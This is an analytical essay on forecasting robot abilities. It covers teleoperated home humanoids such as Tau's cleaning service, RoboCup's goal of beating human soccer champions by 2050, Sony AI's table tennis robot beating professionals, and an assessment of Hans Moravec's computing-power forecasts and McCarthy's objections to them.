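Estimates of the number of humanoids, in homes or elsewhere, are small and inconsistent. The bank Barclays estimates that companies deployed 15,000 in 2025, with 90% in industrial settings, which would leave about 1,500 elsewhere. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, who estimates that about 20,000 were installed that year. He thinks only a few thousand are working and that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. The two estimates differ more on how the robots are used than on how many there are. Both totals are a tiny fraction of the number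 of robot vacuums.

### Tau's cleaning service

In July 2026, Tau Robotics launched a cleaning service in San Francisco that lets selected applicants hire a humanoid instead of buying one. The robots, about 1.3 metres tall, cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Technicians in VR goggles supervise them remotely. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that the robot could not climb stairs by itself and that mostly humans decided where it should vacuum.

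A reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a visit from Tau's cleaning robot without at first saying they were a journalist. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. By then, Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, or about 15 a week since its launch. Its target of 1,000 a week by 2027 is about 70 times that rate.

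Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl told the magazine that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help. If so, it had improved since Koch's interview in August. But disc-shaped robots costing a few hundred dollars have done both chores for years. To make beds and fold laundry, the robot still had to copy a pilot's motions. According to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026), a person was still operating every robot in early December, with some help from AI.

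Tau's low price is also no evidence that it has replaced human labour with something cheaper. Maxam gives the price as $30 an hour, while MIT Technology Review reported that Tau had moved to $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, or $100 for a single visit. A human cleaner in the city charges about $85 an hour on average, according to a Reuters report retold by the Greek site newsit.gr. But at $30 an hour, a robot would have to work for nearly 1,700 hours to cover the cost of building it, not counting pay for the operator and the minivan driver.

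### Remote operation as evidence and as training

Tau's remotely operated robots take out the rubbish for paying customers, one of the chores that Moravec said in 2003 computers would not do for people. But when Epoch AI reviewed autonomous robots in February 2026, it found that none had attempted the whole task of closing a rubbish bag and carrying it out. Someone who saw only Tau's robots could easily date autonomous rubbish removal several years too early.

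Companies don't always disclose that a person is controlling a robot remotely. At a Tesla event in October 2024, robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people remotely controlled some of their actions. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not mention this on stage, according to smartmania.cz. SlashGear describes another Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently because its operator had disconnected.

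Even a robot working on its own may have an easy job. Brooks, who has made his own forecast of when robots will be able to get around almost any home, dismisses many of the videos as "humanoid theater". He writes that the homes in them are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, says companies may also speed up the footage, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life.

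Developers reply that the robots will learn from remote operation, because every session adds to the recordings that imitation learning needs. Homes are also better than factories for making these recordings, because each home has different objects in different places. Børnich describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 provide data from their homes so that 1X can improve the robot, although owners can refuse.

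The argument is sound in principle, but so far the robots have collected little data. A couple of hundred visits by one or two robots would give Tau a few hundred hours of recordings. Figure's collection of videos of people grows by that much in about ten minutes. An hour of remote operation is more useful for training a robot than an hour of phone video, because it includes the robot's own movements, but nobody has published how much more useful. If 1X delivers 10,000 robots and each has one hour-long session a week, it will collect 10,000 hours a week, enough to seriously test the argument.

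If the training works, people should have to steer the robots for less of each cleaning. Launch coverage of Tau's service gave no measure of autonomy, as humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* pointed out, so outsiders have no baseline for projecting progress. Koch expects to phase out the technicians in 2028 or 2029, but Goldberg thinks the science will take another decade.

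## Robot soccer and table tennis against human players

There is no agreed way to score home robots against people, but a sports match compares the two directly. Engineers have built robots to play table tennis since the 1980s and soccer since the 1990s, and the robots have reached very different levels in the two sports. In 2026 a robot arm beat several ranked table tennis professionals, but the best walking soccer robots of 2025 lost to a team of people that included one of the contest's organisers.

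### The 2050 goal and the comparison with chess

*RoboCup* (Kitano, Asada and colleagues, 1997) proposed a yearly robot soccer tournament as a standard problem for testing many technologies together. The first was held in Nagoya, Japan, that year. The founders' goal, set out in RoboCup's *Objective*, is for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the latest World Cup winners by the middle of the 21st century, under the official rules of FIFA, soccer's governing body.

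The founders based their timescale on two precedents. They wrote that it took only 50 years to get from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to the Apollo Moon landing, and only 50 from the invention of the digital computer to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They thought a humanoid soccer player would need "an equally long period".

The first precedent is wrong by 16 years. RoboCup's *Media* page itself dates the Wrights' flight to 1903 and the Moon landing to 1969. The chess figure is about right, since the same page dates ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to 1947.

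The start of the 50 years is harder to determine. The founders counted from their own first contest, which gives 2047. But for chess they counted from the invention of the computer, long before the first contest for chess programs. The nearest equivalent in soccer is the first humanoid robot, WABOT-1, which RoboCup's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022) dates to 1972. Counting from then gives 2022. Counting from the first humanoid contest, in 2002, gives 2052, or 2068 if the project takes as long as the Moon landing really did. The analogy can therefore support almost any date from 2022 to 2068.

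The founders also picked two projects that had already succeeded, so these examples can't show how often 50-year goals fail. The interval varies even among board games. Computers took until 2016, almost 70 years after ENIAC, to beat a leading human player at Go.

Chess had another advantage for a forecaster, which the founders recognised. Programs and people had ratings on the same scale, calculated from the results of their games. In the usual system, the score a player should expect per game, counting a draw as half, is:

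expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A program rated 400 points below the human champion should score about 9% against them. If its rating rises by 40 points a year and the champion's stays the same, it will catch up in ten years. Nobody can make this calculation for soccer robots, because they nearly always play each other. A 6–0 win in a robot final shows which robot team is better, but not how far either team is from human skill.

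The founders listed several differences between the two games. A chess position stays still while the player thinks, and both players can see all of it. One program moves every piece. In soccer the ball keeps moving, each robot sees only part of the field, and the robots have to decide separately what to do. The founders offered these differences as reasons to take up soccer after chess, but they are also reasons to doubt that soccer will take the same 50 years. (In fairness, the founders meant the date mainly as a goal to organise research, and admitted that it might sound overly ambitious.)

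### Soccer in 1997, 2022 and 2026

According to Robohub, the first RoboCup in 1997 had only wheeled robots and simulated teams because only a few laboratories could build a humanoid that walked. *RoboCup-97* (Noda, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998) reports that two teams won engineering awards for wheeled drives that could move in any direction. Humanoids joined in 2002, attempting penalty kicks and other limited challenges, and began to play something like real matches in 2006.

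In 2014 the technical committee of RoboCup's humanoid league drew up a schedule for the remaining 36 years, the *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap*. The table gives its main steps.

| Year | Field length (metres) | Players per side | Minutes per half | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 6 | 20 | Robots |
| 2025 | 30 | 6 | 25 | Robots |
| 2030 | 50 | 8 | 30 | Human amateurs |
| 2035 | 70 | 8 | 35 | Junior champions |
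| 2040 | 90–120 | 11 | 45 | Human teams, under full FIFA rules |

The league soon fell behind. In 2022, 25 years after the first RoboCup, the small humanoids still played four a side on a field 9 metres long, the same length as in 2014. Adult-sized robots played two a side on a 14-metre field. Neither kind could run, because affordable motors lacked the power and the shock of landing would have damaged the gears. The small robots had to get up by themselves after a fall, but a person walked behind each adult-sized one in case it toppled. Several teams relied on picking up their robots every few minutes to reset them.

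By then the committee had given up on fixed dates because it had concluded that progress came mainly from breakthroughs rather than steadily. Under its new plan, the playing field grows when robots from at least three teams can cross the current one in 20 seconds and kick the ball half its length. The committee was best placed to keep a 2050 timetable, but it abandoned its own within about five years and kept only the final date.

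Robots on wheels were much better than humanoids at playing as a team, so the humanoids' main difficulty was evidently staying on their feet. By 2017, the wheeled robots played five a side on an 18-metre field, with quick passes into empty space and hard shots (IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, 2017). *Tech United Eindhoven Middle Size League Winner 2024* (2025) describes a later 22-metre field and robots that used only onboard sensors.

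Robot soccer changed quickly once companies began to sell capable humanoids. Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee, says in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that in 2025 the adult-sized robots played three a side without a handler for each robot, and that some could walk at nearly running speed. She also played on the human team that beat that year's humanoid champions, and found the robots "surprisingly fast", but she gave no score. In The Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament*, a robot maker compared its robots' skill to that of five- or six-year-old children and claimed a top speed of 1 metre per second.

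On 5 July 2026, two teams of humanoids played 11 a side for the first time, in Incheon, South Korea. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the match full-sized but gives neither the dimensions of the field nor the length of play. AIhub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026) lists the same two clubs as winner and runner-up in the middle of three size classes, so the robots were probably shorter than adults. The league was 14 years ahead of its old schedule, at least in the number of players.

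Movement has improved most. DFKI's *RoboCup 2026 Incheon* (2026) attributes B-Human's success to its own software for running, shooting and standing up, which gave it an edge over teams that used the manufacturer's movements. DFKI, a German research centre, is one of B-Human's two parent institutions. B-Human won all eight of its games in the middle class, by an average score of 9.2 to 0.4. There is less evidence of better tactics, because a team could win by such margins just by moving faster than its opponents.

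Much of the gain came from hardware the teams bought. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026) reports that all three humanoid titles went to teams using robots from one Beijing company, Booster Robotics. Teams that buy robots still face difficulties, though. The UT Austin team (2026) had to borrow a robot with different cameras and firmware, and spent much of the first two days adapting its software.

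### A table tennis robot against professionals

Table tennis robots improved slowly for about 40 years after the first prototypes appeared in 1983. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), hundreds of designs followed, but most could only keep up a friendly rally and none played competitively above amateur level. Sony AI is judging its competitors' robots here, including Google DeepMind's from 2024. A 25-year projection made in 1983 would have ended in 2008, when there was no sign that a robot would beat professionals 18 years later.

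Ace, the robot that did so, is a custom-built arm with eight joints. Sony AI's team published its first results in *Nature* in April 2026. The matches took place a year earlier under international rules, with licensed umpires. According to Japan's science agency, JST, five of the opponents had more than ten years' experience and trained for about 20 hours a week. Ace beat three of them and won seven of the 13 games. It lost to both professionals it faced but took a game from one of them (Walia, 2026, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*).

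Sony AI then retrained the robot and invited eight more professionals between February and April 2026. Its *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), which is not peer-reviewed, lists the scores.

| Opponents | Date | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Five elite players | April 2025 | 3 of 5 |
| Two professionals | April 2025 | 0 of 2 |
| Four professional women | February–April 2026 | 13 of 14 |
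| Four professional men | March 2026 | 4 of 10 |

Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight players. Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist once ranked fifth in the world, lost all four of her games to it, 11–6, 11–3, 11–3 and 11–7. She thought the robot could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, who could beat its defence with more power or a better serve.

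The 2026 results call for some caution. Fourteen of the 24 matches had no outside umpire, although Ace did about as well in the ten that had one. All the matches were best of three games, which gave players new to the robot little time to find its weaknesses. A few games ended 11–10, whereas international rules require a two-point lead, so Sony AI must have used a modified scoring rule. These limitations are not enough to explain Ace's 13 wins out of 14 against women of that standard.

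Ace's biggest advantage is its reaction time of about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A ball moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 centimetres before the robot reacts and 2.3 metres, most of the length of a table, before the player does. Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, and three other units measure its spin.

The robot learned its strokes entirely in simulation, using two neural networks. One controlled the arm and received only the kind of imperfect sensor readings it would get in a match. The other, the critic, scored the first network's actions using the ball's exact state. These scores trained the controlling network to anticipate the ball despite imperfect readings, and it played real matches without the critic.

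Real matches still mattered because they exposed errors in the simulation. The team did not discover that its model overestimated air resistance on very fast balls until opponents began to hit harder smashes. It corrected the model, trained larger networks on shots recorded from professionals, and made the arm more than 4 kilograms lighter.

### Why table tennis came first

A table tennis robot has a much smaller task than a soccer robot. Ace has to cover the space around one end of a table 2.74 metres long, and the ball always comes from the other end. The robot has no legs and can't fall over. A full-sized soccer field is about 105 metres by 70, and a humanoid must keep its balance while it runs, turns and kicks.

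Ace also doesn't have to carry its cameras or computers, so the cameras stay steady when the arm swings and the computers can be as heavy as necessary. A soccer humanoid sees only through cameras on its moving body, other players block its view, and weight limits how much computing hardware it can carry.

Table tennis opponents don't make physical contact, but the first people to play the robot Ace still wore helmets, pads and glasses until it had its safety certification. Soccer players collide often, and in 2022 RoboCup considered its humanoids unsafe to play among people. The risk of injury also slows learning. Ace's builders improved it by having it play stronger and stronger people, but a soccer team can't get the same data until professionals can safely collide with its robots.

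Finally, Ace plays alone, while eleven soccer robots have to coordinate who goes for the ball and all keep working. If each has a 95% chance of getting through a half without a breakdown, and breakdowns are independent, the chance that all 11 do is only 57%. Teamwork is probably a smaller obstacle than balance and contact, though, judging by how quickly the wheeled teams pass.

### What to look for by 2035

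Neither chess nor table tennis is a reliable guide to how long soccer robots might take to go from beating amateurs to beating champions. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament in 1967, 30 years before Deep Blue defeated Kasparov. Table tennis robots went from amateur level to beating ranked professionals in about two years. To meet the 2050 goal, soccer robots would have needed to beat amateurs by 2020 if they progressed at the pace of chess, but not until 2048 at the pace of table tennis.

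Under RoboCup's 2022 plan, robots would move to a full-sized field once they could average 3.25 metres per second for five seconds and kick the ball 32.5 metres. Humanoids built for the track already run more than three times as fast, so the plan's endurance test is more informative than its speed test. Halves would last 45 minutes only once robots could play for an average of 15 minutes without human intervention.

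The best evidence would be regular matches against people, with published scores. The 2014 schedule had robots playing amateurs in 2030 and junior champions in 2035. The 2050 goal will be plausible if, by 2035, a humanoid team with limits on its size and strength can beat a good adult amateur side on a full-sized field, with normal tackling and only onboard sensors. A win in a small hall where nobody may touch the robots would be much weaker evidence. If people still can't safely tackle the robots in 2035, the goal will probably be out of reach, because the robots will have only 15 years to learn a contact sport from opponents they have hardly played.

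## Hans Moravec's forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec, who had written the Stanford Cart's vision program, tried to calculate when robots would reach human abilities, whereas RoboCup's founders took the date for their 2050 goal from an analogy with chess. Between the 1970s and 2008 he repeatedly estimated how much computing a human brain does and when an affordable machine would match it, and he expected robots with human abilities to follow. His later forecasts of computing power were good, but robots in 2026 are well behind the abilities he expected at those levels of computing power.

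### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he knew how to program a computer to do the same job. Besides detecting light, the retina picks out edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated from robot vision programs that each detection takes about 100 computer instructions:

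1,000,000 patches × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second

This equals 1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction here is one small piece of work, such as adding two ten-digit numbers.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS. He then plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900. The amount had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He extended the curve and concluded that home computers would reach 10^14 instructions a second before 2030.

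The price of computers mattered because nobody would use a machine worth millions of dollars to do what a person could do for a wage. In 2003 Moravec valued a driver's work at perhaps $10 an hour, while an hour on a supercomputer cost at least $500.

Moravec had some evidence that a lack of computing power held robots back. A vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complicated grey patch at 10 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Computers in AI laboratories stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because falling prices gave researchers more machines but not faster ones. Their power then doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and in those years robots began to drive long distances and find their way around offices. The figures are rough, though. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gives only 25 MIPS for the laptop that steered Navlab 5 across the United States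 in 1995.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so Deep Blue's chess hardware was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. The check is weak because nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov could apply, and a third would also have sounded plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much computing.

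### How the estimate changed

The retina calculation of 1998 was at least Moravec's third attempt. The table draws on his early paper and his summary in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second for a brain | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million of computers by about 1986 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer in about 20 years |
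| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Moravec (1976) made his first estimate of the brain's computing power in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* by assuming that its 40 billion neurons could each switch on or off a thousand times a second. This made the brain about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. The price of electronics had been falling a hundredfold per decade, but he expected a thousandfold fall in the next decade because microprocessors were about to reach a mass market. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he still thought machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade".

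This was a forecast of computing, and it was badly wrong. By Moravec's later figures, a workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and provided 1 MIPS. A million dollars therefore bought about 10^8 operations a second, a ten-thousandth of what he had expected. It did buy 10^12 by 2004, when Virginia Tech built a machine with ten times that power for about $6 million. His ten years had become nearly 30. (His memory was kinder to him. In 2004 he recalled that his first version, written in 1974, had called for an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme and a few billion dollars.)

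In the 1980s he based his estimate on the retina instead, scaling up by the number of neurons, and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose to 10^14. The new target was ten times as much computing at a tenth of the price, but the forecast date hardly changed because computers had started to improve faster.

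Other assumptions about the brain give different estimates of its computing power. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly specialised tissue and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and concluded that Moravec's figure was too low, but scaling by neurons would imply that it was 10 to 100 times too high. Sandberg's own estimate was 10^16 instructions a second, assuming 10^14 links between small groups of neurons, 100 signals a second along each link and one instruction per signal.

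Moravec replied that volume is a better guide to computing power than the number of neurons, since one large neuron might do the work of 50 small ones. He admitted that the retina could do more or less computing for its volume than the average piece of brain.

Estimates of the brain's computing power in this exchange and in Moravec's own papers run from 10^12 to 10^16 instructions per second, a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. The whole range therefore covers 13 years if computing power doubles every year, and 27 if it doubles every two years. A tenfold error in the estimate moves the forecast date by three to seven years. Errors in the doubling time move it more. Personal computers in 2003 had about 1,000 MIPS, so they needed nearly 17 more doublings to reach 10^14 instructions per second. They would get there in about 2020 if each doubling took a year, 2028 at 18 months, and 2036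 at two years.

### The ladder of animals

Moravec did not expect robots to go straight from insect to human abilities. He thought they would repeat the evolution of animals, and he gave each stage a date and, in most versions, an amount of computing. *Robots, After All*, the article of 2003, has the clearest version:

- **Lizard (10,000 MIPS):** a robot the size of a person that can run programs for almost any simple chore but can't adapt if something unexpected happens.
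- **Mouse (300,000 MIPS):** a robot that learns from success and failure. If it keeps banging its elbow, it starts to use the other hand.
- **Monkey (10 million MIPS):** a robot that rehearses a job in a simulation of its surroundings before it moves.
- **Human (300 million MIPS):** a robot that can also reason about what it has simulated.

The dates differ between publications. The first column below comes from *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) and the second from *Robots* (Moravec, 2000).

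| Stage | 1991 | 2000 | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000–2010 | 2020 | 2020 | 2010 |
| Mouse | 2010–2020 | 2030 | About 2033 | No date |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | After 2030 | About 2043 | No date |
| Human | 2030–2040 | By 2050 | About 2053 | 2040 |

Moravec's 2003 forecasts put every stage of robot development at least as far away as his 1991 forecasts had. In 1991, he expected a robot that learned like a small mammal in 19 to 29 years, and in 2003 he expected one in 30 years. His forecast for human-level robots was 39 to 49 years in 1991 and 50 years in 2003.

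The 2008 column comes from *Rise of the Robots*, in which Moravec promised lizard-like robots within two years. The two-year figure may be left over from the older article that this one updates. In the original version, his example of a current laptop was Apple's iBook, released in 1999, with just over 500 MIPS for $1,600. By 2008 he had replaced it with a MacBook that offered about 10,000 MIPS for $1,099. Computing per dollar had therefore doubled about every 1.9 years, roughly half the rate of the late 1990s.

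Moravec also changed his estimates of the computing needed for each stage. In 1991 he thought that 1,000 MIPS would give a robot the brainpower of a reptile. In 2003 he equated 1,000 MIPS with only a guppy, and by 2008 he thought a guppy needed 10,000. Another version of *Robots* adds a frog-like robot in 2015 with tens of billions of calculations a second, the same as the lizard-like robot of 2020. These differences make the forecasts hard to test, because it is unclear how much computing should produce which animal.

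### Did the computing arrive?

As of 2026, whether Moravec's forecast has come true depends on which operations one counts. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, though shops have often charged more. Its theoretical peak is about 10^14 calculations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Moravec's price of $1,000 in 1998 dollars is about $2,000 today, so by this count his forecast came true a few years early. Cheaper cards also reach 10^14 in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use.

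Moravec, however, counted the instructions of general-purpose computers, and used benchmarks that also tested how fast a machine could fetch data from memory. A good desktop processor in 2026 has 16 cores, each running at about 5 billion cycles a second and completing perhaps three instructions per cycle. That makes about 240,000 MIPS, a 400th of the target of 10^14 instructions per second. Since 2003 this measure has doubled only about every three years, and at that rate it will reach the target in about 2051.

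The graphics card is the fairer choice, because finding edges means doing the same simple calculation on every part of a picture, which graphics cards do very well. But Moravec also thought a machine needs about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of that.

His forecast for supercomputers was also right. In 1998 he expected the largest ones to pass 10^14 within ten years. Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power*, written before IBM finished its Roadrunner supercomputer in 2008, puts a $30 million IBM machine above that level. Nobody used that machine to imitate a person. Moravec had predicted this too, because such machines had more valuable work to do.

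### Did the abilities arrive?

The table scores the main forecasts separately for computing and for what robots could do. In the last two rows, the computing column includes a graphics card's arithmetic.

| Forecast | Computing | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reptile-like robot that cleans bathrooms and cooks, 2000–2010 (made in 1991) | On time: 1,000 MIPS in home computers by 2003 | Missed, and still missing in 2026 |
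| Vacuum that maps a home and empties itself, 2010 (made in 2000) | On time | Mapping by 2010, self-emptying in 2018 |
| Lizard-like robot for almost any simple chore, 2020 (made in 2003) | Early: 10,000 MIPS in home computers by 2008 | Missed |
| Mouse-like robot that learns on the job, about 2033 (made in 2003) | Early | Partly: robots learn, but mostly before delivery |
| 10^14 operations a second in a $1,000 machine before 2030 (made in 1998) | About on time | No robot near human level, which he expected only around 2040 to 2050 |

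The lizard forecast is the clearest failure. The robot needed little computing power by today's standards, and Moravec named the jobs it would do. In the best published test in unfamiliar homes in 2026, Figure's robots completed 56% of their attempts at three chores. The first forecast in the table is at least 16 years late, and the third is at least six years late.

Moravec misjudged even a project he ran himself. In 2003 he expected his company, Seegrid, to have its first self-navigating cart ready in about a year. By late 2007 the company had sold a dozen robots.

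Robots also gained abilities in a different order than Moravec predicted. He placed rehearsal in simulation in the monkey stage, around 2043, but Sony AI's table tennis robot learned its strokes that way and beat professionals in 2026. No robot has yet completed the lizard stage, two stages earlier. Moravec did foresee how robots would be trained. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a draft, he expected large computers at the factory to learn from large collections of examples and copy the results into many robots with smaller computers. Figure and its competitors train their robots in much this way.

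### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and supervised Moravec's doctorate, thought Moravec was measuring the wrong thing, because computers were already fast enough and researchers lacked the theory to program them. Moravec recalls him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

McCarthy replied to Moravec's 1976 paper in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much computing power, a thousand times the increase Moravec asked for. He believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, and could perhaps match human vision too. He conceded that the shortest route might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

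McCarthy's best argument was that if researchers already knew how to solve most AI problems by brute force and lacked only speed, as Moravec had claimed, a slow computer should be able to solve them slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to show a working solution for at least one picture, but he had none.

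That is a good reply to the claim about brute force, but it gives too little weight to how researchers find programs, which is by trying one, seeing where it fails and trying another. At nine hours a picture, a laboratory running its computer day and night would process fewer than 1,000 pictures a year. Moravec had made this point in his paper by comparing AI with early flight, where engineers refined wings after they had engines strong enough to lift a bad aeroplane.

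In the later *ripples and puddles*, Moravec allows that a view like McCarthy's can seem plausible for reasoning, but he calls it "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, enough to overwhelm any computer of the time.

McCarthy held to his view in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), writing that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs an enormous amount of computation to match people, its designers have not understood the task. His example was chess, where Deep Blue did many millions of times as much calculation as a person. He wrote that most AI researchers believed the field needed fundamentally new ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. If McCarthy was right, Moravec's method was a mistake,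 because no trend can be used to predict when researchers will have new ideas.

### What deep learning settled

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large collections of examples. Its history supports Moravec's view on computing power. Researchers had the main training method by 1986, and by the end of that decade they were using it to read handwritten digits. It did not transform computer vision until 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on 1.2 million photographs. The training took about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. At nine hours per photograph, McCarthy's computer would have needed about 1,200 years to process the whole collection once.

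Go supports the same conclusion. In 2007 McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and blamed it on a poor understanding of how people divide up the board. The program that beat a leading player in 2016 relied on neural networks trained on millions of positions, with far more computing power than Deep Blue had.

New ideas mattered as well. Most robot foundation models use networks with a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, and nobody could have predicted that date from computer prices. Stanley's software, which learned from a human driver, cut one kind of error 6,300-fold without a faster computer. McCarthy's central claim also remains open. The success of programs that need a lot of computing power doesn't prove that a program needing little is impossible, and he would probably have taken the amount they need as a sign that their designers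 were still missing something.

Neither McCarthy nor Moravec backed neural networks, the method that worked. In 1976 McCarthy rejected the argument that neural networks must be a good design because animals have them. In 1991 Moravec listed them among the fads of the 1980s, which in his experience gave a few simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. In 1998 he still thought that more specialised programs were much better for robots. He was right that computing power would make robot learning possible, but wrong about the kind of program robots would use.

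### Why more computing did not bring the robots

Computing power is one input to a machine's ability, so forecasting ability from it requires an assumption about how much the other inputs matter. The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's assumption in 1998. He noted that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processing speed was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Hanson saw no reason why progress on such problems should keep pace with hardware.

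Moravec also reasoned that if computing sets the pace, a funder could dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In his example, 1,000 researchers would succeed in 20 years. If the funder kept only ten and spent the savings on computers, those ten would have enough computing power in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He called computing "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the day, and agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 10^14 operations a second.

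Many researchers now have that much computing power, and data is one of the bottlenecks. The internet supplied billions of texts and pictures, but robot companies have to make their own recordings of physical work. How fast they can do this depends on people and machines, not on the price of chips.

Robots are also limited by their bodies. In 2008 Moravec wrote that mechanical arms good enough for manual work already existed and only the artificial brain was missing. Yet 1X's humanoid NEO was slow at simple chores even when a person controlled it. Some of that slowness comes from the headset and controls, but much of it must come from the robot's hands, joints and sense of touch, which more computing power would not improve.

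Moravec's predicted sequence of robots also depended on buyers. He expected each success to attract more investment, so that robot vacuums would lead to robots with arms for dusting and scrubbing. The vacuums sold, but customers did not need to pay for an arm to get clean floors.

In 2003 Moravec tried to allow for the time it takes to design a robot's mind by estimating it from evolution. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and he thought robots had made the same progress in about 20 years. At that rate, the remaining 350 million years to humans should take robots about 35 years, which gives 2038. He ranked the robots of 2003 with guppies mainly because their computers had the power he had assigned to a guppy's brain, so this estimate doesn't independently support his dates.

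In 2008, Moravec described what would prove him wrong. If computing power was not enough, he wrote, people would someday find animal or human skills that robots could not master "even after they have enough computer power to match the whole brain". By his figures, a $2,000 graphics card now does over 300 times as many operations a second as a mouse's brain, yet no robot can get around an unfamiliar house as well as a mouse. He could fairly reply that programmers have had such cards for only a few years, but he never said how many years they should need.

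## What the cases share and how uncertain a 25-year trend is

Moravec projected computing power, which is one input to robots. The table instead starts from the early machines and lists what an observer could have measured about 25 years later.

| Early machine | Measure | Then and later | Growth factor | Doubling time | Still missing at the later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey, 1970 | None that anyone repeated | Prepared rooms, then ordinary offices by 1995 | None | None | Long runs without trouble, useful hands |
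| Stanford Cart, 1979 | Average speed | 4 metres an hour, then 30,700 in 2005 | 7,700 | 2 years | Driving in traffic |
| Table tennis robots, 1983 | Wins against professionals | None, and still none in 2008 | Undefined | Undefined | Competitive play above amateur level |
| Honda E0, 1986 | Speed | 0.07 or 0.22 km/h, then 9 in 2011 | 125 or 42 | 3.6 or 4.6 years | Dependable walking with nobody there to catch the robot |
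| Motorway cars, 1995 | Human help | People on board, then remote staff in 2026 | None, because the kind of help changed | None | Uninterrupted motorway service |
| RoboCup, 1997 | Wins by humanoids against good human teams | None, and still none in 2022 | Undefined | Undefined | Running, playing without handlers |
| ASIMO, 2000 | Speed | 1.6 km/h, then 41.7 for another robot in 2026 | 26 | 5.5 years | Stopping safely near people |
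| Roomba, 2002 | Chores done by its maker's home robots | One, then two by 2026 | 2 | 24 years | Any chore that needs hands |
| Berkeley towel robot, 2010 | Speed and success at folding | The 25 years end in 2035 | Not yet known | Not yet known | In 2026, the whole job of doing laundry |

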